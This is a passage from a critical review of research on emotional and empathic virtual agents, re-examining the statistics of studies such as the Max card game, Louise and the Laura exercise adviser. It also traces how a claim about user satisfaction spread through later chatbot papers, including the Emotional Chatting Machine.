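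Prendinger, Mori and Ishizuka report eight degrees of freedom, the most possible when comparing two groups of five people with each person counted once. But with eight degrees of freedom, a t of −5.49 gives a p-value of about 0.0006, not the published 0.0002. The published value fits about eleven degrees of freedom, which would be possible if the cases were the interview's ten questions, each averaged over the five people in a version. Two sets of ten allow between 9 and 18 degrees of freedom in the type of t-test they used. They do not explain the calculation, so this is an inference, and the p-value may be a misprint. But treating questions as cases would fit their description of how skin conductance developed over the interview.

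If the test did count questions, the evidence is far weaker than the p-value suggests. One unusually calm person among the five with the supportive companion would lower the group's average on all ten questions, and the test would in effect count that person ten times.

### A card player who was happy for the opponent

The team's next experiment, *Evaluating Affective Feedback of the 3D Agent Max in a Competitive Cards Game* (Becker, Prendinger and colleagues, 2005), shows how much the interpretation of skin conductance depends on the situation. Prendinger and Ishizuka, with colleagues at Bielefeld University, had people play the card game Skip-Bo against Max, a three-dimensional character who made faces, grunted and moaned but did not speak.

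They randomly assigned 32 people, all but one of them Japanese, to four versions of Max, eight to each. One version showed no emotion, and another showed only self-oriented emotion, such as happiness at his own good moves. The other two also reacted to the player. The "positive" Max was happy for players who did well and sorry for those who seemed distressed, while the "negative" Max was distressed by players' good moves and smiled sarcastically when they seemed frustrated.

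Skin conductance was higher with the positive Max than with the negative one (t(48) = −3.48, p = 0.0006), and higher than with the Max who cared only about his own game (t(38) = −3.1, p = 0.002). In the quiz, by contrast, the character's sympathetic behaviour was associated with a fall in skin conductance. Becker and colleagues conclude that the positive Max was the most stressful because it is unnatural for an opponent to be pleased when the player is winning. Players also rated him the second most irritating, after the Max without emotion.

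The published statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. Two groups of eight give at most 14 degrees of freedom, so the reported 48 cannot come from counting people. The test evidently counted as cases the 87 moments Becker and colleagues had picked out, when someone made a particularly good run of moves. The p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value, even though Becker and colleagues call the high skin conductance with the positive Max counter-intuitive.

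It is also doubtful that the signal meant stress. In this experiment the team recorded the activity of a cheek muscle, which they treat as an indicator of negative emotion, and it was lowest with the positive Max. The team's own job-interview program would have classified high arousal without negative valence as "joyful". The irritation ratings still suggest stress, however, and eight players per version are too few to settle the question.

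The questionnaire had 25 items, including several on how players felt about the game. All but two of the 32 players said they liked playing it, and everyone wanted to play again, which left little room for Max's emotions to make players more satisfied. The emotions did clearly make him seem more human. Players rated the two empathic versions as more like a human being than the other two, in a test that counted each person only once (t(30) = −3.42, p = 0.001).

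## Which emotion matters: a blackjack partner and a comforting agent

Max's sympathy may have unsettled people because he was playing against them. Becker and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with similar conditions, the character played blackjack beside the participant. Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005) found in *Computers that care* that people rated this character more favourably when it showed empathic emotion, but not when it showed self-oriented emotion.

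Two years later, Timothy Bickmore and Daniel Schulman tested whether an agent comforts people better by understanding them correctly or by letting them say whatever they like. Their results, in *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, slightly favour understanding, though the evidence is weak.

### Four versions of a blackjack partner

In blackjack, each player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Players at the same table do not compete with each other, so one player's win does not hurt the others, and a character can be pleased about it.

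The character showed self-oriented emotion, empathic emotion, both or neither:

| | No empathic emotion | Empathic emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **No self-oriented emotion** | Shows no emotion | Reacts to the participant's fortunes |
| **Self-oriented emotion** | Reacts to its own fortunes | Reacts to both |

Brave and colleagues also compared male pairs with female pairs, which made eight groups. They had 96 participants, an average of 12 per group, and each person met only one version.

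This design uses every participant to measure the effects of both empathic and self-oriented emotion. Researchers can measure the effect of empathic emotion by comparing the 48 people who saw it with the 48 who did not. Half of each group also saw self-oriented emotion, so that cannot explain a difference between the groups. Max's versions did not allow this comparison because both versions that reacted to the player also expressed emotion about Max's own game.

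People who saw empathic emotion rated the character as more likeable and trustworthy, thought it cared more about them, and felt more supported. Self-oriented emotion did not have these effects.

The sample was much larger than those of the Tokyo experiments, but the experiment could still have missed a small benefit from self-oriented emotion. With 48 people on each side of the comparison, it had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

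Showing that one kind of emotion works better than the other is also harder. One effect can be statistically significant and the other not, even when they are similar in size. The direct test compares the 24 people who saw only empathic emotion with the 24 who saw only self-oriented emotion. With groups that small, it would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 40% of the time.

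None of the four ratings measures user satisfaction. Three describe the character, and felt support describes how the participant felt. The trustworthiness rating measures trust, despite its name. Paiva and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that empathic agents lead to "more trust", which is accurate for ratings. The ratings don't show whether people would take the character's advice about when to stop drawing cards.

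### Why empathic emotion might work better

One explanation is that empathic emotion shows people how the character regards them. A blackjack partner who is sorry when you lose appears to be on your side, which is a reason to like and trust them, while one who is delighted with their own hand shows only that they want to win.

This explanation fits the results, but two of the four ratings are weak evidence for it. If a character expresses sympathy for a player's loss, asking the player whether it cares is close to asking whether they noticed the sympathy. Liking and trustworthiness are more informative, because a player could notice the sympathy and still find it irritating or fake.

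Another possibility is that people like attention. A character that reacts to the player's cards is visibly following the game, whatever emotion it shows. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for this in several comparisons that grouped the kind and sarcastic versions of Max against the two versions that ignored the player's feelings. Players found the versions that reacted to them more attractive (t(30) = −2.2, p = 0.018) and tended to feel less lonely with them (t(30) = 1.66, p = 0.053), even though half of the players who faced a reacting version had the sarcastic Max.

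But these p-values are one-sided, and only the result for attractiveness would be significant in a two-sided test. Players also tended to rate the kind Max as more caring than the sarcastic one (t(14) = −1.6, p = 0.068), so they seem to have noticed the difference in attitude.

The emotion also has to fit the situation. In *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (2019), people played a game against agents that differed only in the emotions they displayed. All the agents used the tit for two tats strategy, cooperating until the other player had defected twice in a row. One agent's emotions came from the OCC model, a psychological theory in which emotions depend on how events affect a person's goals, among other things. Another agent displayed emotions at random.

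Even random emotion made the agent seem warmer, more open and more of an individual, but also less rational, mature and civil. The agent with meaningful emotions did better on both sets of traits. Some emotion may be enough to make a character seem more like a person. That would fit the blackjack result, since a character can seem more human without seeming kinder to the user.

### Louise and the problem of understanding

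A program needs information about the user's situation to show empathic emotion. This is easy to get in a card game, where the program tracks who won, but much harder when an agent is supposed to comfort people about something it cannot observe.

Bickmore's earlier health advisers avoided the problem by having users choose what to say from a menu, which made their meaning unambiguous. But many users complained that they could not express themselves. One said, "I don't feel that it gets the true feeling". Letting users speak freely would have addressed the complaint, but the software of the time could not reliably recognise emotions from speech, text or sensors. Bickmore and Schulman feared that responding to the wrong emotion could leave people angrier than not responding at all.

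A designer therefore had to choose between restricting what people could say and responding to them badly. Bickmore and Schulman predicted that responding accurately would always matter more for comforting people than letting them speak freely, because accurate responses show a better understanding of what the user says.

They tested this with Louise, a life-sized character on a 50-inch screen who had a synthesised voice, gestures and facial expressions. The 16 participants, all but one of them students, believed that Louise understood speech, but an experimenter in the next room was listening and controlling the character.

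Each participant met both versions of Louise in one session, and Bickmore and Schulman balanced the order across participants. This design compares people with themselves, so it needs fewer participants than one that compares separate groups.

Before each conversation, participants did three minutes of mental arithmetic on a computer, which was meant to make them mildly anxious. The program told them that the average score was 60%, but set the time limits slightly too short for them, so they typically got only 30 to 40% right. Every failure set off a sound that pilot participants had found extremely annoying. Louise then appeared and asked, "How are you feeling right now?"

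In the accurate version, the participant chose one of six answers: stressed, anxious, exhausted, disappointed, "I've been better" or great. Louise looked happy if the answer was "great". For any other answer, the screen showed a close-up of a concerned face, and Louise gave a suitable empathic reply.

In the free version, the participant could talk about their feelings in their own words. Louise nodded when they paused and sometimes said "tell me more". Whatever the participant had said, Louise then replied, "Really? That is interesting to hear", with a neutral expression.

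### What Louise's users reported

Participants filled in the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a standard mood questionnaire, before the arithmetic and after talking to Louise. The questionnaire has separate scores for positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, and negative ones, such as nervousness. Sensors recorded heart rate and skin conductance. After each conversation, participants also answered four questions about Louise on a scale from 1 to 7, including "How satisfied were you with Louise?"

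Bickmore and Schulman excluded one person whose results were extreme on several measures. These are the averages for the other fifteen:

| Measure | Accurate replies | Free speech | t(14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in positive feelings | −2.47 | −4.87 | 2.18 |
| Change in negative feelings | +2.93 | +2.93 | 0.00 |
| Heart rate after the conversation | 75.6 | 77.0 | 1.71 |
| Change in skin conductance | −0.16 | −0.36 | 1.07 |
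| Satisfaction with Louise | 3.20 | 2.60 | 2.07 |
| Wish to continue with Louise | 3.27 | 2.87 | 1.57 |
| Liking for Louise | 3.27 | 2.87 | 1.38 |
| Feeling that Louise cares | 3.07 | 2.67 | 1.70 |

The accurate version did better on six of the eight measures. Negative feelings rose by the same amount in both versions, and skin conductance fell further after free speech, but this difference was not significant.

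The paper describes two differences as significant, in positive feelings and in satisfaction. But with 14 degrees of freedom, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a t of at least 2.145, and the t for satisfaction is 2.07 (p ≈ 0.057). The published p-value for heart rate is two-sided, and by that standard only the result for positive feelings is significant, and only just (p ≈ 0.047). With eight measures, one such result could easily be due to chance.

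The mood scores also give limited support to the idea that Louise comforted people. The arithmetic was meant to make participants anxious, but the two versions did equally well on the negative scale, which includes nervousness. They differed in positive feelings, which were lower after both conversations than before the arithmetic but fell less with the accurate version.

This is one of the few early experiments that asked about satisfaction, although the question was about Louise rather than a service. Ratings were low, and neither version reached the scale's midpoint of 4 on any of the four questions. Even if people preferred the accurate Louise, they did not much like either version.

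When the experimenter asked which version was more comforting, only eight participants had a preference, and six of them chose the accurate one. If people were choosing at random, a split at least that uneven would happen almost 30% of the time.

### Was it accuracy?

The free version of Louise did not guess at people's feelings, so it could not get them wrong. It gave everyone the same bland reply and showed no emotion, which Bickmore and Schulman considered the best practical response to unrestricted speech. The two versions therefore differed in accuracy, in expressed emotion, and in whether the reply depended on what the participant said.

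Someone who described their embarrassment and heard "That is interesting to hear" might reasonably have thought Louise was not listening. One participant who preferred the accurate version complained that in the other version Louise "didn't seem to respond to anything". The result may mean only that people prefer replies that reflect what they said.

For the same reason, the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that sophisticated emotion recognition is unnecessary and can be "counter-productive". The experiment used no emotion-recognition software. Testing that claim would require a third version of Louise that guessed people's feelings from free speech and was sometimes wrong.

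Language models change the choice that Bickmore and Schulman faced, because people can write in their own words and the model can respond to the details. A model can still misjudge what someone feels, so Bickmore and Schulman's worry about wrong guesses still applies. Their experiment also cannot show which part of an empathic reply helps, because Louise both recognised the participant's feeling and looked concerned about it. A 2026 experiment did vary two kinds of empathy separately, in language models.

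People may also differ in what they want from a comforting agent. Women were more eager than men to continue with the free-speech Louise (t(13) = 2.23), but with only fifteen people this result is only suggestive.

Bickmore, Fernando and colleagues later found a similar pattern with touch. In *Empathic Touch by Relational Agents*, they put an animated face on top of a mannequin and used an inflatable glove to squeeze the user's hand during a comforting conversation. The squeeze improved how users saw their relationship with the agent, but only if they were comfortable being touched by other people. Without the face and voice, the squeezes did not communicate particular emotions. Participants who felt the same squeeze twice gave it the same emotional label about 6% of the time, no better than chance.

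### Beale and Creed's review of the evidence

By 2009 there were enough experiments for a substantial review. Beale and Creed (2009), in *Affective interaction*, restated the main studies' results in terms of the emotional effects they had demonstrated, so that different kinds of agent could be compared. They found similarities and inconsistencies between experiments in different domains. They observed that developers often gave agents emotions without understanding how these would affect users, and offered guidelines for future experiments.

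Rehm (2008), in *She is just stupid*, had similarly described user studies of virtual characters as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. Foster, Deshmukh and colleagues (2015), in *How does affective robot feedback influence learner experience*, cite Beale and Creed to say that emotional expressions in virtual tutors rarely make the interaction worse but do not always improve learning. The review is therefore weak evidence that emotional agents generally satisfy users better.

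Some of the findings probably conflict because the experiments gave characters different roles. Sympathy from a blackjack partner raised liking, while sympathy from Max, a Skip-Bo opponent, came with higher skin conductance and more irritation than some of the alternatives. The measures also differed, and players might have rated the sympathetic Max as likeable too if the main questions had been about that.

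Even small differences in the task may matter. Foster and colleagues sent 37 pupils aged 11 and 12 on a treasure hunt around their neighbourhood. Some used a paper map, and others a tablet with a virtual robot that commented on their answers. The robot told some pupils "correct" or "incorrect", and others "well done" or "too bad". Its face and gestures were the same for both groups.

Pupils who got the emotional comments rated the questions as harder than the other two groups did. In the Tokyo quiz, the difference was in the opposite direction but not significant. Foster and colleagues suggest that "too bad" may have made mistakes feel worse, and that praise may have made correct answers feel like more of an achievement.

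They could not check this against the pupils' answers, because a technical failure made them unusable. The pupils also did the hunt in pairs, but the analysis treated them as individuals. Two children who share a tablet and a difficult route are likely to give similar ratings, so the evidence is weaker than the analysis implies.

### How far the two results reach

Unlike most conversational systems, the blackjack partner and Louise could hardly be wrong about the user. The blackjack program had access to the result of each hand, Louise's menu showed the experimenter what the participant felt, and the scripts supplied a suitable reaction. Both experiments are therefore evidence about sympathy that fits the user's situation, and a system that has to infer what has gone wrong may not do as well.

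Both characters also had little to offer besides sympathy. The blackjack partner had no task to do for the player, and Louise could not change the arithmetic scores, so it is not surprising that sympathy affected how people rated them. A customer whose parcel is missing wants the parcel too, and may judge a sympathetic reply mainly by whether it helps to find it.

Both experiments also measured first impressions. In *The Impact of an Embodied Agent's Emotional Expressions Over Multiple Interactions*, Creed, Beale and Cowan (2014) built Rachael, a simulated health professional who encouraged people to eat more fruit and vegetables, and compared an emotional version with an unemotional one over 49 days. Laura, an exercise adviser that Bickmore and Picard designed, had already shown care for users over a month, but as part of a larger set of friendly behaviours.

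Participants ate more fruit and vegetables during the 49 days but lost some of that gain afterwards. The two versions did not differ significantly, although participants' comments strongly favoured the emotional Rachael. Participants viewed the agents less favourably over time, which Creed and colleagues attribute to the novelty wearing off. Ratings from a single session may therefore overstate how much people will like a character a few weeks later.

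## Laura, an exercise adviser that showed care for a month

Nine years before the Rachael study, Bickmore and Picard tested in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* whether people still welcome a caring character after the first few meetings. Their character, Laura, talked to people on their home computers for a month and encouraged them to exercise. People who met a caring version of Laura liked it more, felt more cared for and were keener to continue than people who met a plain version, but they did not exercise more or log in more often.

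### Why a month

Studies of characters usually consisted of a single session, which rarely lasted more than an hour. Bickmore (2003), in *Relational Agents*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Picard and Justine Cassell, suggests that people may find characters engaging in such a short session simply because they are new. Bickmore and Picard give the example of Clippit, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office. They reason that it must have done well in short tests, or Microsoft would not have released it, but many people came to hate it with repeated use.

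A single session is also too short for a relationship to form. In psychotherapy, the bond and shared purpose between therapist and client typically take about seven sessions to stabilise. Bickmore therefore planned 30 conversations and phased in Laura's social behaviour over the first seven. Other researchers have since run a trial of the same length with language models.

### What the three groups received

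Bickmore recruited people around MIT who wanted to be more active. Of the 101 who started, he left out ten, most of whom had stopped within the first week. The remaining 91 were mostly students, with an average age of 25. They received $25 and could keep the pedometer that counted their steps.

The recruiting website assigned people at random to three groups. Everyone recorded their daily activity, saw charts of their progress and read short pages about walking. The 31 people in the control group did only this. Of the rest, 27 also talked to the plain Laura and 33 to the caring Laura. Both versions asked about exercise, gave the same health information, and got people to commit to an amount of exercise before the next conversation.

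Laura was an animated woman with a synthesised voice, and her conversations with users took three to five minutes. Users chose most of their replies from a menu. They were asked to use the system daily but logged in on only 18 or 19 of the 30 days on average.

### How Laura showed care

The caring Laura began by asking how the user was. If the user chose "I'm not feeling so great" and then reported having the flu, Laura said "I'm sorry you're sick", which expresses empathic emotion, and "You must be feeling miserable", which shows cognitive empathy. She looked concerned as she said such things. Separate scripts covered users who were injured, tired, stressed, angry or frustrated, and others covered users who still felt that way the next day. The plain Laura had no such exchanges.

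The caring version also made small talk about topics such as the user's studies or weekend plans. Users could decline by saying they were in a rush. The program stored what they said, so Laura could later ask about an exam or suggest that a user who liked films go to the cinema as a reward. Conversations ended with a question such as "So, when can we get together again?"

The two versions of Laura also differed in politeness. The caring Laura greeted users by their first name and made requests more directly, as a friend would, while the plain Laura said "Hi!" and made requests more indirectly, as a stranger would. This difference stayed constant through the month, whereas the caring Laura's small talk, jokes and remarks about the relationship increased over the first seven conversations.

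The caring Laura also appeared closer to the viewer and gestured and nodded more. Bickmore had intended to give the plain version a neutral face, but a late concern that this might convey more than a lack of friendliness led him to use the same warm face for both. The plain Laura therefore still expressed some emotion, even though it kept to the subject.

### What people thought of Laura

The main measure was the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire on which therapy clients rate their relationship with the therapist. It has separate scores for their bond, their agreement on what to do, and their agreement on goals. Bickmore changed some wording so that people who knew that computers don't understand or care could answer honestly. One statement, for instance, is that Laura cares "in her own unique way".

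Bickmore and Picard report these averages:

| Rating | Plain Laura | Caring Laura | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 7 (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 4.51 | 0.04 |
| Bond, day 27 (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| Agreement on what to do, day 27 (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.21 | 0.28 |
| Agreement on goals, day 27 (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.86 | 0.42 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 5.21 | 0.02 |
| Closeness of the relationship, day 30 | 2.26 | 2.52 | 0.06 |
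| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 (1 to 4) | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.01 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 44 (1 to 4) | 2.04 | 2.62 | 0.04 |
| Wish to continue with the whole program, day 30 (1 to 4) | 2.92 | 3.00 | 0.17 |

In the last conversation, users could say goodbye with "Bye" or "Take care Laura, I'll miss you". Of those with the caring Laura, 69% chose the sentimental farewell, compared with 35% of those with the plain one (p = 0.004).

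Bickmore and Picard looked at individual statements from the bond questionnaire to see whether people felt cared for. After four weeks, people with the caring Laura agreed more that Laura cared about them (t = 2.39), was concerned about their welfare (t = 2.19) and liked them (t = 2.56). They also agreed more that "Laura and I trust one another" (t = 2.05). These answers are part of the bond score, so they are not additional evidence of a stronger bond.

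The p-values are one-sided. In a two-sided test, the bond on day 27, liking, the wish to continue on day 30 and the farewell would still be significant, but the bond on day 7 and the wish to continue on day 44 would not.

A more serious problem is that the published averages don't match the test results. The averages seem to come from only 52 people (since 35% is 8 of 23, and 69% is 20 of 29), but most of the tests used 59 or 60. The averages and their spread give a t of about 1.1 for the bond on day 27, compared with the reported 2.26, and about 1.6 for liking, compared with 2.04. The seven or so people missing from the averages could account for this, but only if their ratings differed greatly between the versions. The result for the farewell holds up better, with a t of about 2.6 compared with the reported 2.80.

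### Wanting to continue and actually continuing

The caring Laura made people more willing to continue with Laura, but not clearly more willing to continue with the program. They did not use the program more during the month either. Bickmore recorded logins on an average of 17.6 days for people with the caring Laura, 19.2 for those with the plain one and 19.3 for those with no Laura. The differences were not significant, but they may have been smaller than they would have been if people had used the program freely, since participants had agreed to log in at least five days a week and got reminders if they missed more than three days in a row.

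The study has no published rating of overall satisfaction. The closest measure is usefulness, on which the two versions did not differ significantly (2.6 for the caring Laura and 2.3 for the plain one, out of 5). Across both versions, 15% of people called Laura very or extremely useful, while 57% said this of the progress charts. When discussing participants' wish to continue, Bickmore and Picard mention that three people in the caring group pleaded with the researchers to keep the program running, but the one Bickmore quotes wanted it for keeping track of steps.

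### What happened to exercise

Laura's purpose was to get people to do at least 30 minutes of moderate activity on most days and, as a secondary goal, to walk 10,000 steps a day. The caring version did no better at this than the plain one:

| Measure | No Laura | Plain Laura | Caring Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of activity a day, days 1 to 7 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Minutes of activity a day, days 22 to 30 | 39 | 41 | 39 |
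| Minutes of activity a day, days 38 to 44 | 27 | 34 | 32 |
| Steps a day, days 1 to 7 | 8,242 | 9,425 | 8,800 |
| Steps a day, days 22 to 30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |

None of the differences between groups was significant. Minutes of activity did not increase during the month and fell once the program ended. Bickmore notes that the final measurement coincided with the end of term, the start of winter and, for many people, Thanksgiving.

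Bickmore and Picard nevertheless report that all groups became significantly more active, because people reached 30 minutes of activity on more days a week. With the plain Laura, the average rose from 4.4 days in the first week to 6.25 in the last. But the last "week" ran from day 22 to day 30, and they seem to have counted all nine days. With a maximum of seven, an average of 6.25 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 2.2, and the published one is 2.54. Scaled to seven days, the average rises only from 4.4 to 4.9 with the plain Laura and from 4.2 to 4.8 with the caring one, and it falls slightly in the control group.

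One reason for the lack of progress is that 54 of the 91 people already averaged more than 30 minutes a day when they started. Bickmore therefore repeated the analysis with the 46 least active people. In the last nine days, people with either version of Laura reached 30 minutes on 5.7 days, compared with 3.4 for those without her (one-sided p = 0.022). The two versions were nearly equal, at 5.8 days for the caring Laura and 5.6 for the plain one. An adviser that checks up on inactive people may help them, but these results show no added benefit from the adviser's care.

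The exercise results also qualify the abstract's claim that people trusted the caring Laura more. People reported more trust in the questionnaire, but they did not follow her advice any better.

Bickmore suggests that a bond may not be enough to change behaviour without agreement on goals and how to reach them. Laura's scripts hardly dealt with either. Laura appeared to negotiate, but the goal was always 30 minutes and 10,000 steps. Another explanation is that people with the plain Laura already felt accountable. One of them said they felt bad telling Laura they couldn't exercise. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since Bickmore had calculated that it needed 30 people per group, and only 30 of the least active people had either version of Laura.

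### Complaints about Laura

Bickmore interviewed some of the participants afterwards, and many others left written comments. The most common complaint was that Laura was repetitive. The scripts had 974 steps, and Laura usually chose at random from several ways of saying the same thing, but most people still came to find the conversations predictable during the month. One person could almost predict Laura's lines after six or seven days. Another started checking email between replies.

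For some people, this made the program less effective. One user of the caring version said talking to Laura was more motivating at the beginning than later, and no longer felt a need to impress her. Another said that hearing someone repeat the same encouragement would eventually make them think the person didn't care. Scripted sympathy is especially prone to this problem because a kind sentence loses some of its meaning when it is always worded the same way.

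People also disliked the menus. A participant who fell ill could not find an option that described the problem and said they would rather talk to a person. Others objected to the voice or to the whole idea. One user of the plain version wrote, "Personally I detested Laura".

When asked whether Laura cared about them, many people gave a qualified yes, such as "as much as a computer can care". Others said no because they had been talking to a machine. Some liked that Laura was a machine, since they could admit to missing a goal without embarrassment. Others said they would have worked harder for a human trainer and would have felt worse about letting one down.

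### How much of the effect was emotion?

The caring Laura differed from the plain one in eight kinds of behaviour, only some of which expressed emotion. People may have liked being asked about their studies, remembered or called by their name. The study did not test sympathy and chat separately. Bickmore and Picard acknowledge that some of the behaviours may have had no effect and call for research into which ones work. They also raise the question about menus and free speech that Bickmore and Schulman later tested with Louise.

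The caring Laura also had more to say. In Bickmore's two sample conversations, the caring version takes 40 turns and the plain one 16. Bickmore notes that this greater variety may have contributed to the caring version's effect, because repetition bothered people most in the plain version. Some people may have preferred the caring Laura because she bored them less, regardless of her sympathy.

Creed and colleagues came closer to testing emotion on its own with the two versions of Rachael. They wrote that nobody had yet examined an agent's simulated emotion over repeated meetings, presumably because Laura combined sympathy with many other features. As with Laura, people preferred the emotional version, but it did not change their behaviour more than the other version did.

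The two studies seem to disagree about whether the appeal lasts. Rachael's faded over the weeks, whereas the bond with the caring Laura was about as strong on day 27 as on day 7. But Bickmore first measured the bond after a week, when some of the novelty had probably worn off, so the figures would miss any drop in the first few days. People also rated their liking for Laura only once, at the end.

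## How findings about skin conductance came to be cited for user satisfaction

Bickmore and Brave had both asked people what they thought of a caring character. But an influential early paper on training neural networks to write emotional replies justified the work by citing the two Tokyo experiments, whose main evidence came from sensors on people's fingers.

In *Emotional Chatting Machine*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017) present what they believed was the first attempt to add emotion to a chatbot trained on millions of messages. They write in the introduction that addressing emotion in dialogue systems "can enhance user satisfaction", citing the 2005 journal article on the quizmaster. Later they cite the same article for the firmer claim that empathetic displays "led to an increase in user satisfaction". They also cite an article on the Empathic Companion, the comforting character from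 the mock job interview, for the claim that an empathetic agent can contribute to "a more positive perception of the interaction".

The experiments don't support either claim. In the quiz, the apology lowered skin conductance but made no significant difference to the students' ratings. Mori and colleagues list the scores for only "some questions", so the students may have answered others, but the team mentioned no satisfaction result there or in the abstract of the 2005 article. In the job interview, participants received no questionnaire, so they didn't report how they perceived the interaction.

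Zhou and colleagues may have assumed that calmer users are more satisfied. This is plausible, but the quiz is poor evidence for it, because the students who calmed down more did not give clearly better ratings.

The Tokyo team chose body signals partly to avoid relying on what users report. Prendinger, Ma and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Interaction with Synthetic Agents Using Attention and Affect Tracking*, likewise propose judging characters by physiology "rather than questionnaires". Because this method does not ask users about their experience, it cannot directly measure their satisfaction.

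### How the claim spread

At least three later overviews repeated versions of the claim. *Emotionally-Aware Chatbots* (Pamungkas, 2019) surveyed chatbots that recognise or express emotion. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on sentiment analysis, which uses software to detect opinions and feelings in text. *A Review of Affective Generation Models* (Nie and Zhan, 2022) covered programs that generate emotional text, speech, faces and movement.

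| Overview | Claimed benefit of emotion | Tokyo experiment cited |
|---|---|---|
| Pamungkas | Improves user satisfaction | Job interview |
| Poria and colleagues | Meant to improve interest and engagement | Job interview |
| Nie and Zhan | Enhances user satisfaction, "leading to positive perception" and fewer breakdowns | Quiz and job interview |

Nie and Zhan probably adapted their sentence from the introduction of the Chatting Machine paper, since the wording is nearly identical and two of the three sources match. The third source is the Empathic Companion article, which Zhou and colleagues cite in a later passage, also for positive perception. Zhou and colleagues listed satisfaction, positive perception and fewer breakdowns as separate benefits, but Nie and Zhan's "leading to" suggests that satisfaction produces the other two.

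Pamungkas attributes the satisfaction claim to the job interview instead of the quiz, which makes the match worse, because the interview had no ratings at all. Poria and colleagues are more careful, since they describe engagement as an aim rather than a finding. But the interview could not have shown whether the companion made people more engaged, since it had a fixed ten rounds. (Pamungkas and Poria and colleagues each cite one other work as well.)

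Poria and colleagues also refer readers to Pamungkas for an overview of emotional chatbots. For the Tokyo part of the claim, all of these papers depend on the same two small experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem to a reader who checks several of them.

### How the Chatting Machine writes an emotional reply

The Chatting Machine consists of two connected neural networks. An encoder turns the user's message into lists of numbers that represent its content, and a decoder uses them to write a reply one word at a time. At each step, the decoder calculates how probable each word in its vocabulary is, given the message and the words it has already written. Zhou and colleagues trained it on about 218,000 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and 4.4 million replies to them.

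Someone has to choose which emotion the program expresses from six categories: like, happy, sad, angry, disgust or other. To learn how people express each one, the program needed training replies labelled by emotion. There were too many to label by hand, so Zhou and colleagues used a separate classifier, which had been right about 62% of the time on sentences that people had labelled. Many of the labels must therefore be wrong, though Zhou and colleagues considered them good enough for training.

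Three additions push the decoder towards the requested emotion. The simplest is a list of 100 numbers representing the emotion category, which the decoder receives at every step.

Another is the "internal memory", which tracks how much of the emotion remains to be expressed. After each word, the program multiplies the memory by numbers between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink. If every step halved it, about 6% would be left after four words. Training penalises the program for any emotion left over at the end of the reply. This is meant to let the program express the emotion without sacrificing grammar.

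The "external memory" separates emotional words, such as "lovely", from ordinary ones, such as "day". Before each word, the program calculates a weight, α, for how likely the next word is to be emotional:

probability of an emotional word = α × its probability among emotional words

probability of an ordinary word = (1 − α) × its probability among ordinary words

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of choosing an emotional word, α, is 0.3, "lovely" has a probability of 0.5 among emotional words, and "day" has a probability of 0.1 among ordinary ones. "Lovely" then has an overall probability of 0.15 and "day" 0.07, so "lovely" is more likely than "day" even though ordinary words are more likely in general.

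Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a user complains of the "worst day ever" after arriving late because of traffic. A basic network without these additions replied, "You were late." The Chatting Machine replied "I am always here to support you" for the emotion "like", "It's depressing" for "sad" and "The traffic is too bad!" for "angry".

Expressing a requested emotion differs from showing empathy. Zhou and colleagues point out that a friend may respond to a sad story with sympathy, while an enemy may respond with happiness. The Chatting Machine can write either kind of reply, and whether the reply suits the user depends on who chooses the emotion category.

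### What the judges scored

To evaluate the program, Zhou and colleagues had it reply to 200 posts, once in each of the six categories. Three judges compared these replies with those from the basic network and from a version that had only the list of numbers for the category. They scored each reply's content from 0 to 2, depending on whether it was appropriate, natural and something a person might have written. They also recorded whether it expressed the requested emotion, and which system they preferred in each pair.

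| Measure | Basic network | Category numbers only | Chatting Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content score (0 to 2) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Replies with the requested emotion | 15% | 36% | 42% |
| Preferred to the basic network | – | 60% | 61% |

The basic network had no way to follow a request for an emotion, so it was bound to do badly on that measure. The Chatting Machine was much better at pleasant emotions than unpleasant ones. Judges found the requested emotion in about 70% of its happy and "like" replies, but in only 31% of the sad ones and 22% of the angry ones. Its angry replies also scored lower for content than the basic network's (0.98 compared with 1.22). An automatic check with the classifier that had labelled the training data gave a much higher overall figure for requested emotions than the judges' ratings did, at 77%.

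The preference result comes closest to measuring satisfaction, and Zhou and colleagues conclude from it that diverse emotional replies are "more attractive to users". But the preferences came from judges who had not written the posts and who read isolated replies instead of having a conversation. The judges also knew which emotion each reply was supposed to express, so they may have preferred some replies partly because those replies matched it. The person who was stuck in traffic may not be helped by "It's depressing", even if a judge correctly marks it as sad.

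There were also only three judges. They rated enough replies to make the differences statistically significant, but many ratings from three people cannot establish what most people would prefer. Poria and colleagues tried the Chatting Machine and similar programs and thought the programs tended to produce generic and "emotionally incoherent" replies.

This kind of evaluation was common. Pamungkas describes four evaluations by human judges, including this one, and users did not rate their own satisfaction in any of them. In one, judges estimated whether a reply would have a positive emotional effect on someone else.

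The alternative is to ask the person who received the reply. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested how well dissatisfaction can be detected from what people write next in a chat. It checked the results against users' own reports of whether the previous reply had dissatisfied them, rather than against an outside reader's opinion.

### A booking assistant tested by its users

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had people talk to an emotional assistant for tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a taxi in Cambridge, then asked them how they felt. They do not cite the Tokyo experiments.

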